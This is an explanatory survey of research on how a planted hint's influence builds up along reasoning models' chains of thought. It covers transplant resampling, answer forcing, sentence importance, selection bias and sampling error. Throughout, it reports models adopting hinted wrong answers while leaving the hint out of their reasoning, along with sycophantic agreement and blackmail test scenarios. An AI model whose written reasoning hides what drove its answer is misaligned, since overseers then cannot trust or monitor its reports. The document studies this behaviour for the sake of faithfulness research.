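# How a hint's influence develops along a model's chain of thought

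## What is a hint experiment on a reasoning model?

A hint experiment tests whether the reasoning a language model writes before answering reflects what determined the answer. Researchers give the model a multiple-choice question twice, once unchanged and once with a hint (many papers call it a cue), which is an added remark that favours one option, usually a wrong one. The favoured option is called the hinted answer. Models often switch to the hinted answer, sometimes without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. Researchers have counted such cases since 2023, and more recently they have tried to find out at what point in the reasoning the hint takes effect.

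### One prompt, many chains of thought

Reasoning models are language models that developers train, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. That text is the chain of thought, or trace. The model produces it one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each point the model takes in everything written so far, the prompt included, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random in line with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole trace c, given a prompt x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

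p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · p(c₃ | x, c₁, c₂) · …

A different draw early on can send everything after it elsewhere. One run recalls a fact that settles the question, another never recalls it, and the two end at different answers. So a prompt fixes a distribution over traces, and through them a distribution over answers:

p(a | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(a | x, c)

The sum runs over every possible trace c. There are far too many traces to compute it exactly, but we can estimate it by running the model many times and counting the answers.

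In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single trace is a poor basis for claims about what caused an answer, and they design their method around this. They sample at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature sets how random the sampling is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. Many hint studies use temperature zero and one trace per prompt. That is enough to count mentions of the hint over thousands of questions, but it cannot show how close the model came to answering differently on any one of them.

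### One question asked twice

Chua and Evans (2025) give an example in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* The question asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The correct answer is option (A), Mississippian, and option (B) is Hohokam. Without a hint, the model QwQ-32B-Preview answers (A). Chua and Evans then add a line before the question saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the model answers (B).

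One switch proves little. Models change their answers for no interesting reason in about 1 to 5% of cases, by Chua and Evans's count, simply because the output varies or the wording of the prompt changed. Their hints moved reasoning models on roughly 10 to 30% of questions, which is well clear of that noise, but for a single question the remedy is repetition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model picks (B) in 12 runs out of 100 without the hint and in 57 out of 100 with it. The hint's total effect is the difference:

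total effect = p(B | hint for B) − p(B | no hint) = 0.57 − 0.12 = 0.45

Macar and colleagues ran this procedure on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model, with questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions across many subjects. They ran each question 100 times with a professor hint and 100 times without, and used 40 questions on which the hint made the hinted answer more frequent by at least ten percentage points. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used the same model on medical questions, but with only ten runs per condition. They required a gap above 0.2, which means at least three extra runs out of ten, and chance alone will sometimes produce that. In the invented example, the standard error of the total effect is about 6 points with 100 runs per condition and about 19 points with ten.

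The total effect is a property of the question, not of any particular run. If the hint only ever adds (B) answers, then 12 of the 57 hinted runs would have ended at (B) anyway, but the count doesn't show which 12. If someone picks one of these traces and attributes its answer to the hint, there is about a one in five chance that they are wrong.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used six kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, a claim that the model gave the target answer earlier, a reordering of the options so that the target always comes first, a fake answer key in the question's metadata, a note on what the automatic grader expects, and an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission. Five of these are answer hints, which state that the answer is (B) without giving a reason. The exception is the reordering, which makes no claim about the answer. An evidence hint supplies a claim that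 supports an option, such as a fabricated clinical finding, and leaves the model to draw the conclusion.

### Silent traces

Both kinds of trace occur on the temple-mound question. In one, the model first favours Mississippian, then writes "But the professor chose (B) Hohokam", looks for what it has missed and switches to (B). In the other, it connects the Hohokam with the temple mounds, as if recalling a fact, and concludes (B). The second trace is silent because it never mentions the professor. If the hint influenced this answer, it did so through a false statement about archaeology.

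Researchers usually have a second language model sort the traces using a written rubric, and the rubrics differ. Chua and Evans count a trace as acknowledging the hint only if it describes the hint's effect on the answer, so repeating the hint is not enough. Linzmayer and Elhadad call a trace silent only if no sentence refers to the assertion or, for an evidence hint, states or paraphrases the planted claim. A trace that mentions the professor's view in passing therefore doesn't count as acknowledgement under the first rubric, but it isn't silent under the second.

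The second definition is the useful one for questions of timing. If a trace names the hint, a model that receives the trace without the original prompt still learns what the professor thinks. A silent trace can pass on only the hint's effect on the reasoning. On a blind sample of 100 items, a human annotator agreed closely with Linzmayer and Elhadad's judge (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Macar and colleagues chose their silent traces by hand, one per question.

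Researchers disagree about what it means when a trace doesn't mention the hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a short text can never list everything that shaped an answer, so a missing mention may show only that the trace is incomplete. They sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k hint-following traces mentions the hint. With a professor hint, this chance came close to 90% at k = 16 for gemma-3-4b-it, a small instruction-tuned model, but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or took the form of black squares beside an option, sampling more traces hardly raised the chance. So at least some traces omit the hint partly by chance, since other traces sampled for the same question mention it.

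An Alignment Forum post, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, offers two more reasons why a model might not mention the hint. Training may teach models to leave such information out, or the sentences in a trace may be there to help the model reach an answer, and mentioning the hint doesn't help with that.

### From 2023 to current models

Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023. According to Young, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these changed the models' answers but that the explanations did not mention them. The models they tested predate reasoning models. When Chua and Evans repeated the test in January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 described a professor's influence in 59% of the cases where it switched its answer, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's comparable non-reasoning model. A few months later, Chen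 and colleagues used six kinds of hint and found that reasoning models disclosed the hint's influence less often, 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically gave the same answer to both questions and changed their facts or arguments to fit. This happened in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1. With a hint, unlike in these natural cases, the experimenter has a known cause to switch on and off.

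Young has the broadest figures on how often hints are acknowledged in the traces of current open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Across 12 models and 10,276 answers that switched to the hinted option, Young found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of the traces. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

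The method of judging traces strongly affects how many count as acknowledging the hint. In a companion paper by Young (2026), three ways of judging the same traces gave overall acknowledgement rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The spread was far wider for the professor hint. A judge that asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint counted 53.9% of traces, while a pipeline that first accepted any phrase such as "professor believes", and sent only the remainder to a panel of judges, counted 97.3%. Unless the phrase matching produced false matches, no more than about 3% of those traces never mentioned the hint. Linzmayer and Elhadad likewise found the hint missing from 2 to 19% of traces, although it was missing from 10 to 93% of the visible responses that followed them. Traces that never mention the hint are a minority, at least when the hint is explicit and the model is a recent open one,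 and the step-by-step experiments study that minority.

Frontier models also follow hints, sometimes without acknowledging them. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) put a wrong answer in the metadata of graduate-level science questions that each model could otherwise solve. All eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, chose that answer more often with the hint than without it. The rate at which they followed the hint without acknowledging it exceeded the no-hint baseline by 3 points for gpt-oss-120b and by 38 points for GPT-5.5. Acknowledgement also depends on how the model receives the information. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted signs of a user's preferences instead of answers. All 15 open-weight models they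 tested were less likely to say they had decided to follow a preference when they had to infer it, and less likely when it came from a tool than when it was in the user's message.

Nobody outside the developer can properly run the check on several of the newest models. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 never return the raw chain of thought, only summarised text on request. If the summary doesn't mention the hint, a judge cannot tell whether the raw trace also left it out or the summary dropped it. These models also don't allow prefilling, according to the guide, so a user cannot write the start of the model's message and have the model continue from there. Step-by-step experiments need both the raw trace and the ability to restart the model partway through it, which is largely why the direct evidence on timing comes from small open models such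 as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

### When does the hint act?

Neither of the two standard measurements shows when a hint takes effect. The total effect compares only final answers, so a hint that slightly influenced every sentence and a hint that influenced only the last one could both score 0.45. Counting mentions doesn't show timing either, because a silent trace has none, and a mention may not coincide with the hint's influence. A model can name the professor in its closing lines after leaning towards (B) for a page, or name the professor at the start and then reason without regard to the remark.

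To see when a hint takes effect, researchers need to measure its influence at many points along the trace. The main method is transplant resampling, which moves the opening part of a hinted trace onto the same question without the hint and lets the model finish many times. An influence curve plots the rate of hinted answers against how much of the trace was moved. Macar and colleagues considered in advance that a hint might add a slight bias that accumulates, or might affect only one part of the trace, either early, in how the model frames the question, or late, in how it weighs the evidence. Adding a jump at a single sentence gives three patterns that cover most of the debate. The percentages below are invented to show the shape of each pattern.

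| Pattern | None of the trace | First quarter | First half | First three quarters | Whole trace | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | ▁▃▅▆█ |
| Abrupt | 10% | 10% | 85% | 90% | 90% | ▁▁▇██ |
| Late | 10% | 10% | 15% | 25% | 90% | ▁▁▁▂█ |

In the gradual pattern, the hint biases many small choices about which fact to recall or whether to double-check. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. In the abrupt pattern, nearly all of the hint's influence comes through one sentence, which in the temple-mound case might be the false claim about the Hohokam. In the late pattern, most of the trace reads as it would have without the hint, and the answer shifts only as the model settles on a conclusion.

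The patterns can overlap. "Abrupt" describes how steep the rise is and "late" describes when it happens, so a jump in the final sentence is both. A late rise is the hardest to interpret, because a model may commit to its answer near the end of a trace even without a hint.

A hint can affect the answer in two ways, because the prompt x appears twice in the second formula above, once in the probability of the trace and once in the probability of the answer given the trace. The hint can change the written reasoning, which then changes the answer; this is the text-carried effect. The hint is also still in the prompt when the model chooses an option, so it can affect the answer through the model's internal states, the numbers it computes at each token, without passing through the text; this is the direct effect. Suppose a complete silent trace yields (B) 50% of the time on the unhinted question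 and 95% of the time with the hint back in the prompt. The 45-point difference is a direct effect, which can't be detected by reading the trace.

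## How is a hint's influence measured at each step?

At each point where researchers stop a trace, they can let the model continue reasoning and count the final answers it reaches, or they can make it answer immediately. The two measurements can give opposite results for the same trace, so any claim about when a hint acts depends on which one was used.

### Transplant resampling

Macar and colleagues begin with a silent trace that the model wrote with the hint in its prompt and that ended in the hinted answer. If its sentences are S₁ to S_N, the procedure is:

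1. Cut the trace after sentence Sᵢ.
2. Place the sentences S₁ to Sᵢ after the question without the hint, as if the model had written them there.
3. Let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
4. Record V(i), the share of these continuations that give the hinted answer.
5. Repeat for every sentence from the first to the last.

V(0) is the rate of the hinted answer on the plain question, with no sentences moved. Plotting V(i) against i/N gives the influence curve. In an illustration from *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, the hinted trace has 30 sentences, and moving the first eight raises the rate of the hinted answer from 10% to 30%, so those eight sentences add 20 percentage points of support.

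The model that writes the continuations never receives the hint, so if it gives the hinted answer more often than it otherwise would, the transplanted sentences must be the cause. Macar and colleagues describe this as a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through something in between, in this case the text. They compare it to activation patching, in which researchers copy internal states from one run of a model into another.

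Each point on the curve requires many complete continuations. Linzmayer and Elhadad cut their traces only after every fourth sentence and drew 30 continuations per cut, which took 28,870 continuations for 40 traces. Cutting after every sentence and drawing 100 would have taken about 13 times as many. They also ran the procedure in reverse, taking silent traces in which the model had resisted the hint and placing them after the prompt that contained it. The resulting curve starts at the hinted rate and shows how quickly sound reasoning lowers it.

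This method may be weakened because the transplanted text comes from a different prompt. Macar and colleagues call an edit to a trace off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written the new text at that point. In scenarios where a model could use blackmail, they found that sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect on the outcome, while replacements that the model generated at that point had much more. A transplanted silent trace is a milder case, since the same model wrote it in answer to almost the same prompt. Still, if some of its sentences were very unlikely without the hint, the model might ignore or correct them, and V(i) would then understate their influence.

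### Answer forcing

Answer forcing is older and takes much less compute. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut each trace after every sentence and had the model choose an option immediately. They counted how often this forced answer matched the one the model gave after the full trace. They took an early match as a sign that the model had probably settled on its answer before writing the rest of the trace. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. The model had 175 billion parameters but was not a reasoning model, and its traces averaged only four sentences, which left few points at which to measure change.

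Reasoning can be useful even when the model's answer stays the same. The discussion under the post *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* points out that a model may start with a hunch and spend the trace checking it. The check is useful if it overturns the hunch on even a few similar problems.

In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) later measured the probability of the final answer instead of checking only whether the answer matched, which gives each trace its own graded curve. For reasoning models, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) adds the marker that ends the reasoning after each step, followed by the opening words of an answer, and lets the model complete it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) takes the probabilities of options A to D directly from the model's output, which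 avoids repeated sampling and therefore sampling error.

If the hint is still in the prompt when the model gives its forced answer, the curve also includes the hint's direct effect. Researchers can avoid this by forcing the answer on the hint-free prompt, but the forced answer and V(i) still measure different things. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separate the two for correct answers. Commitment is the model's chance of being right if it stops now, and verdict is its chance of being right if it keeps reasoning. The two are equal at the end of a trace. Before that, the gap between them is the amount by which further reasoning will, on average, change the forced answer's chance of being right.

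Zhou and colleagues also inserted a misleading hint at 90 points where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model, already had the correct answer to a maths problem. The hint was a remark, in the model's own voice, that it had made an error and that the answer should be some wrong value. Forced answers right after the remark were correct in only 32.2% of cases and gave the suggested wrong value in 64.4%. When the model was free to continue, it ended at the correct answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the remark. A curve of forced answers would therefore show a large effect at the remark, while a curve of continuations would show almost none. Because this hint was in the reasoning rather than the prompt, and the model could check it by calculation, the result is only weak evidence about how professor hints work. It does show that a forced answer can follow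 a suggestion that the model would reject if it kept reasoning.

Forcing an answer can also miss a turning point that shows up in the model's continuations. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes a trace about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first heads for 20, because each of the five digits stands for four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, since the leading 6 needs only three. At sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and from there its continuations are correct far more often. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 misses this change because the model has decided on a calculation but hasn't done it yet. It only arrives at 19 around sentence 41.

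For the same reason, a forced-answer curve tends to show an influence later than it began if the influence works through planning. Suppose a hint affects which fact the model tries to recall. V(i) rises as soon as the model starts trying to recall that fact, while the forced answer may not change until the model has written the fact down. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) measured answer probabilities at the end of each step and found that models often go from changing guesses to a stable answer in a single step. Such a jump shows when the answer became available, but its cause may lie many sentences earlier.

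### Sentence importance

A related use of resampling is to measure how much one sentence matters. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations from just before a sentence and 100 from just after it, and compared the two distributions of final answers. Their measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the distribution without the sentence and Q the distribution with it, then

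D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · log [P(a) / Q(a)]

where the sum runs over all answers a. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

When the model continues from just before the sentence, however, it often writes the same sentence again, or one that means the same. Bogdan and colleagues therefore drop those continuations and keep only the ones in which the replacement says something different. They call the result counterfactual importance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes a certain sentence 90% of the time, that it reaches (B) in 80% of continuations with that sentence and that it reaches (B) in 20% with any other. The rate just before the sentence is

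0.90 × 80% + 0.10 × 20% = 74%

so an influence curve rises by only six points when the sentence appears. Counterfactual importance compares 80% with 20%. A sentence on which the answer depends can thus leave hardly a mark on the influence curve, because the model was going to write it anyway.

The choice of measure also affects which sentences seem to matter. Bogdan and colleagues analysed 20 traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten difficult maths problems. Calculations had the largest effect when measured by forced answers, whereas sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt, including those in which the model backtracked, ranked highest by counterfactual importance. Counterfactual importance can still miss an idea's effect, since a model may drop the idea and bring it up again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly until the idea stays out of the rest of the trace.

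Sentence importance doesn't show whether a sentence came from the hint, because it compares the sentence with its alternatives under the same prompt. A sentence can decide the answer even if the model would have written it just as often without the hint. A sentence can also regularly accompany an answer without causing it. In an experiment on screening job applicants, Macar and colleagues found that traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. To attribute a step to the hint, researchers need to know both how much the hint changed the chance of the sentence and how much the sentence changed the answer.

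### How the steps add up

These two quantities combine in a simple way. Let t be the text written so far, and V(t) the chance that the model, continuing from t without the hint, ends at the hinted answer. Let p(s | t) be the probability that its next sentence is s without the hint, and q(s | t) the probability with it. The unhinted model has to write some next sentence, so V(t) is an average over all the sentences it could write:

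V(t) = Σ p(s | t) · V(t, s)

Here V(t, s) is the value after sentence s. The right-hand side is also the expected value of V one sentence later if the model writes that sentence without the hint. So V can rise or fall along individual unhinted traces, but it stays level on average.

A quantity with this property is a martingale. Zhou and colleagues prove the property for any fixed way of continuing a trace, and *BRIAR* (2026) uses it to divide the credit for a final answer among the steps that led to it. The only condition is that the original trace and the continuations come from the same model with the same sampling settings. Forced answers lack this property and can drift steadily in one direction as the model works towards a conclusion, so a rise in a forced-answer curve is not evidence of outside influence. V has no expected drift when there is no hint.

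If the hint is in the prompt, sentence s has probability q(s | t) instead. Subtracting V(t) from the new average gives the expected change at that step:

expected change = Σ [q(s | t) − p(s | t)] · V(t, s)

A sentence contributes to this sum only if the hint changes its probability. Since any probability that some sentences gain must be lost by others, the sum is zero unless the sentences the hint makes more likely lead to the hinted answer more often than those it makes less likely.

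The nudged-reasoning post suggests that a sentence supporting the hinted answer might have a 5% chance of appearing without the hint and 10% with it. Suppose this sentence leads to the hinted answer 60% of the time and every alternative leads there 20% of the time. Then V is 22% before the step. With the hint, its expected value after the step is 24%, so the hint adds two points, and twenty such steps would add 40.

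No single trace shows this two-point change. V jumps from 22% to 60% if the supporting sentence appears and falls to 20% if it doesn't, so a small, steady bias can produce curves with large jumps. Most of each jump comes from chance, in the sense that the unhinted model would sometimes have written the same sentence. The hint's contribution is how much more often the jump happens, which can only be measured across many traces.

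The changes in V along a trace add up to its last value minus its first, because the intermediate values cancel. Averaged over all the traces that the model writes with the hint, the last value is the rate of the hinted answer when the reasoning comes from the hinted prompt but the answer comes from the hint-free one. The first value is the baseline. The difference between them is the whole text-carried effect, and the expected change at each step is that step's share of it. If the baseline is 12% and complete hinted traces lead to (B) 50% of the time on the hint-free prompt, the average curve shows where in the trace the 38-percentage-point increase accumulates.

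### Traces that end in the hinted answer

This calculation needs all the hinted traces, including those in which the model rejected the hint. The published transplant studies mainly use only some of them. For each question, Macar and colleagues picked one silent trace that gave the hinted answer, and the main analysis of Linzmayer and Elhadad has the same requirement. Selecting traces this way makes sense for explaining how the model arrived at a wrong answer, but the curves would then rise even if the hint had no effect.

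Suppose a model without a hint answers (B) to a question 10% of the time, and its next sentence is equally likely to raise that chance to 20% or lower it to 0%. The average over all traces is still 10%. But no trace that drops to 0% can end in (B), so every trace that ends in (B) passed through 20%. If researchers collect only those traces, V doubles at this sentence in every one of them, even though the model received no hint. V must then keep climbing towards 100%, because these traces all end in (B).

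The size of this effect follows from Bayes' rule. Among traces that end in (B), a sentence appears with probability p(s | t) · V(t, s) / V(t) instead of p(s | t). Averaging V over these new probabilities gives

expected rise among selected traces = variance of V(t, s) / V(t)

The variance is across the sentences the unhinted model might write next. In the example it is 0.1² = 0.01, and dividing by 0.10 gives a rise of 0.10, or ten percentage points. The variance cannot be negative, so selected traces never fall on average, and they rise most where the answer is most uncertain. The curve therefore reflects where the model normally settles on an answer, with or without a hint.

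Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, prove the same result for traces that end in the correct answer. They reasonably take it as a sign that reasoning accumulates evidence, because the sentences in these traces do make the answer more likely. In a hint experiment, however, the same rise doesn't show whether the hint was responsible for those sentences.

Even without hints, curves from traces that end correctly vary in shape. Bachmann and colleagues resampled traces on competition maths problems 128 times per point and kept those that ended correctly. Depending on the model, only 15 to 45% of the curves rose without a substantial drop. Between 36 and 62% contained a sharp increase over a short stretch of text, and up to 20% stayed low until a spike near the end, which usually came from a guess.

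### Matched clean traces

To tell what the hint adds to the curve, researchers compare the hinted trace with a matched clean trace, selected because it reaches the same wrong answer. The model writes the clean trace for the same question without the hint, and researchers cut and resample it in the same way. Its curve starts at the same baseline and also ends near 100%, so the height of the climb is no evidence of a hint. The useful comparison is where along the trace each curve rises.

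If the hinted curve rises later than the clean one, the hint has probably delayed the point at which the text commits to (B). If the two curves have the same shape, the hint may still have had a large total effect by making the model's ordinary routes to (B) more common without creating new ones. In that case, the curve rises at the model's usual point for that question.

Neither transplant study included this control. Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge the omission and note that without the control they cannot distinguish a late rise from a model's ordinary tendency to commit to an answer late. For many questions, unhinted traces that end in the hinted answer would have been easy to collect. At a baseline of 12%, about twelve of a hundred unhinted runs end in (B), and Macar and colleagues had already made a hundred such runs per question. But if the unhinted model never gives the hinted answer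 to a question, there are no clean traces to match. Leaving such questions out would bias the sample towards those on which the model was already inclined to give the wrong answer.

Researchers could also average the curves of all hinted traces instead of selecting traces by answer. This average is easy to interpret because the unhinted model's average is flat. But some hinted traces mention the hint, and moving them onto the new prompt carries the hint with them. Keeping only the traces that don't mention it would again select partly by answer if the model mentions the hint more often when it follows it than when it rejects it, or the reverse.

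Matched traces should also be similar in length. Zhou and colleagues show that when lengths differ, averaging over only the traces still running can be misleading. For the 1.5B model, this average accuracy fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, even though the traces still running at 4,096 tokens had improved by 8.5 points. The average fell because the traces that finished in between, and so left the group, were mostly correct. Plotting against the fraction of the trace, as both transplant studies do, keeps every trace in the average throughout, but the averaged curve can still show a smooth slope when individual traces jump sharply at different positions.

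Token limits can also distort the measurement. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) argues that studies of truncated traces should compare each continuation with a fresh start that has the same total number of tokens. With this control, most of the apparent turning points disappeared, and fresh reasoning failed to match the value of part of a trace in only 1 of 178 cases. The paper measured how often models solve problems, and extra tokens alone help with that. In a hint experiment, giving the hinted and clean traces the same token limit should remove most of the problem.

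### Sampling error

Even with the right control, every point on an influence curve is an estimate. If n continuations give the hinted answer at rate V, the standard error is √(V(1 − V)/n), which is largest when V is 50%. The change from one point to the next is the difference between two such estimates, so its error is about 1.4 times as large. The last column of the table gives the largest upward jump to expect from noise alone on an 80-sentence trace whose true curve is flat at 50%.

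| Continuations per point | Error of one point | Error of one jump | Largest jump from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 7 points | about 17 points |
| 30 | 9 points | 13 points | about 31 points |
| 20 | 11 points | 16 points | about 38 points |

Macar and colleagues used 100 continuations, and Linzmayer and Elhadad used 30. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) used 20 to find the sentences where models commit to agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion.

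The largest jump on a curve is almost always an overestimate. Each measured jump is the true change plus an error, and the largest of 80 jumps is likely to include an error that inflated it. Any cut-off creates the same problem. Duszenko counts a sentence as an anchor only if it changes the rate of correct answers by at least 50 points. That is about three standard errors, so few of these anchors will be pure noise. But a sentence with a true effect of 40 points qualifies only if the error adds at least ten, so its recorded effect is at least 50. Choosing the sentence with one set of continuations and measuring its effect with a new set corrects this bias.

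Noise also affects timing estimates. Linzmayer and Elhadad describe each curve partly by the first position at which V reaches 50%. Suppose V is really 40% at ten successive cuts. With 30 continuations per cut, there is about an 85% chance that at least one of the ten estimates reaches 50%, which makes the crossing appear too early. Their other summary, the curve's average height, is less sensitive to noise because errors in both directions largely cancel.

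Some researchers account for the uncertainty when they define a jump. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses 50 continuations per step and counts a value as high only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above one half, which requires a measured rate of at least 64%. A climb from low to high counts as sudden if one step covers at least half of the curve's full range, and as gradual otherwise. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), an earlier study that resampled at individual tokens, fitted a statistical model to test whether a series contains an abrupt change. The result of any such rule also depends on how far apart the cuts are. If researchers cut only after every fourth sentence, four modest rises in a row appear as a single large rise.

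More continuations make the curve of one trace more precise, but they don't show whether other traces behave the same way. In their experiment on job applicants, Macar and colleagues instead generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged over groups of sentences with similar meanings. A single continuation gives almost no information about one sentence, but the average over hundreds of similar sentences can be precise. They also avoided the selection problem by keeping every trace, whatever its answer.

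## Does the influence build up gradually?

Macar and colleagues conclude that a hint's influence builds up gradually. When they moved silent hinted traces onto the unhinted question one sentence at a time, the model gave the hinted answer more and more often, and usually no single sentence accounted for the rise. They attribute this to nudged reasoning, in which many slightly biased choices add up. The gradual rise is consistent with that explanation but also with others, and some of the better evidence for nudged reasoning comes from elsewhere.

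### The experiment on hinted exam questions

The experiment covers one model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B) and one kind of hint (a professor's opinion), with one silent trace for each of 40 MMLU questions. On every one of these questions, the hint added at least ten percentage points to the hinted answer.

Macar and colleagues call the effect subtle because the unhinted model usually continued from the transplanted biased reasoning, without correcting it, and reached the hinted answer more often. They had considered that a hint might produce badly illogical reasoning. In that case, the continuations would have started by correcting the transplanted text, and the curve would have stayed near its baseline. They also call the effect diffuse, because the rate usually rises gradually over the trace, and cumulative, because biased steps throughout the trace contribute to it. In their March 2026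 conference slides, they put this more strongly, writing that there is "no single pivot point".

They plot ten individual curves and, for all 40 questions, the median and the middle half of the values at each position. A smooth median can hide large jumps in individual curves, and they don't report how many curves contain one, so it is unclear how often "usually" is.

The undated blog post *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* (CoT is short for chain of thought) reports that, on 28 of the questions, the average rate of the hinted answer rises from 30% with nothing transplanted to 99% with the whole trace. The post also reports repeated questions in the source data. A list of 47 problems contains only 38 different questions, so the 40 traces may not all be independent.

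A baseline of 30% is high for one particular wrong answer out of four. On average, the model was already giving the hinted answer slightly more often than if it had guessed at random. The results apply to questions on which the model is unsure, and a hint may work differently where the model is confident.

### How small biases could add up

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, which describes the same experiments, treats a trace as a series of choices. The model chooses which part of the prompt to highlight, which fact to recall, how to phrase it, what to infer from it and whether to go back and check. Often more than one option is reasonable, and the hint makes some of them more likely. On this view, the model does reason its way to an answer, but the hint biases its reasoning.

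Zaman and Srivastava give examples, from other models, of traces that change under a hint they never mention. Some hinted traces contain a false fact. In one, the model takes an "electrical path" to be a physical path that must stay clear of obstructions. In another, it abandons a correct line of reasoning, skips options such as glaciers and grasslands, and reaches the hinted answer. Any of these changes could be one of many small influences on the answer. But a single false fact can also decide an answer, so the examples don't support the gradual account over the abrupt one.

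The account also implies a limit on silent nudges. The hint can make a sentence more likely only if the model detects, in a single forward pass (the computation that produces one token), that the sentence favours the hinted answer. If the model worked out the connection in writing, the nudge would no longer be silent. The group infers that silent nudges can bias a judgement but would be poorly suited to complicated scheming.

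A toy calculation shows how far small biases can go. In the group's example, the hint raises the chance of a supporting sentence from 5% to 10%. Over 30 sentences, the model would write 1.5 such sentences on average without the hint and 3 with it. Suppose each one doubles the odds of the hinted answer, which start at 1 to 9, or 10%:

without the hint: 1/9 × 2^1.5 ≈ 0.31, which is a 24% chance

with the hint: 1/9 × 2^3 ≈ 0.89, which is a 47% chance

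An increase of five percentage points per sentence leads to an increase of 23 points in the answer. A reader of the trace would hardly notice, because three supporting sentences in thirty is not unusual.

The calculation omits sentences that oppose the hinted answer, so even the unhinted model drifts from 10% to 24%, when its average should stay level. Suppose instead that every sentence other than the supporting ones lowers the odds by just under 5%. The unhinted average then stays at about 10%, and the hinted average, taken over the possible numbers of supporting sentences, is about 24%. The hint therefore adds 14 points instead of 23, still enough for the question to have entered the experiment. If the hint also made opposing sentences rarer, it would add more.

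Both versions assume the bias is the same at every step. They show that many small biases would be enough to change an answer, but not that this is how hints work.

### Would a clean trace climb too?

Macar and colleagues selected traces that end in the hinted answer, so some of the climb would appear even without a hint. They had no matched clean traces to measure this effect. Their appendices report further tests on the blackmail scenario, maths problems and résumés, but none shows how much of the climb is due to selection.

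The high baseline adds to the doubt. If the hint raised the rate of hinted answers on a typical question from 30% to 50%, and never moved a trace away from the hinted answer, three in five of the traces that gave that answer would have done so without the hint. The share is probably higher for silent traces, because a trace that cites the professor before switching is more likely to be one that the hint changed.

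In the corrected toy case, an average unhinted trace has 1.5 supporting sentences. Unhinted traces that happen to end in the hinted answer have about 2.6, and hinted traces that end there have about 4.3. The hint therefore added about 1.7 sentences, the difference between the two groups that end in the same answer. Comparing the hinted traces with average unhinted ones would overstate the effect as about 2.8 sentences.

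*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* has the closest thing to a clean-trace control. Its author transplanted the 14B model's traces into two smaller models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, and let those models finish. The hinted traces ended in the wrong answer and the unhinted traces in the correct one. The table shows how often the smaller models gave the transplanted trace's answer.

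| Model that continues | Transplanted trace | With no trace | With the whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | hinted, wrong | 30% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | unhinted, correct | 33% | 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | hinted, wrong | 30% | 77% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | unhinted, correct | 36% | 84% |

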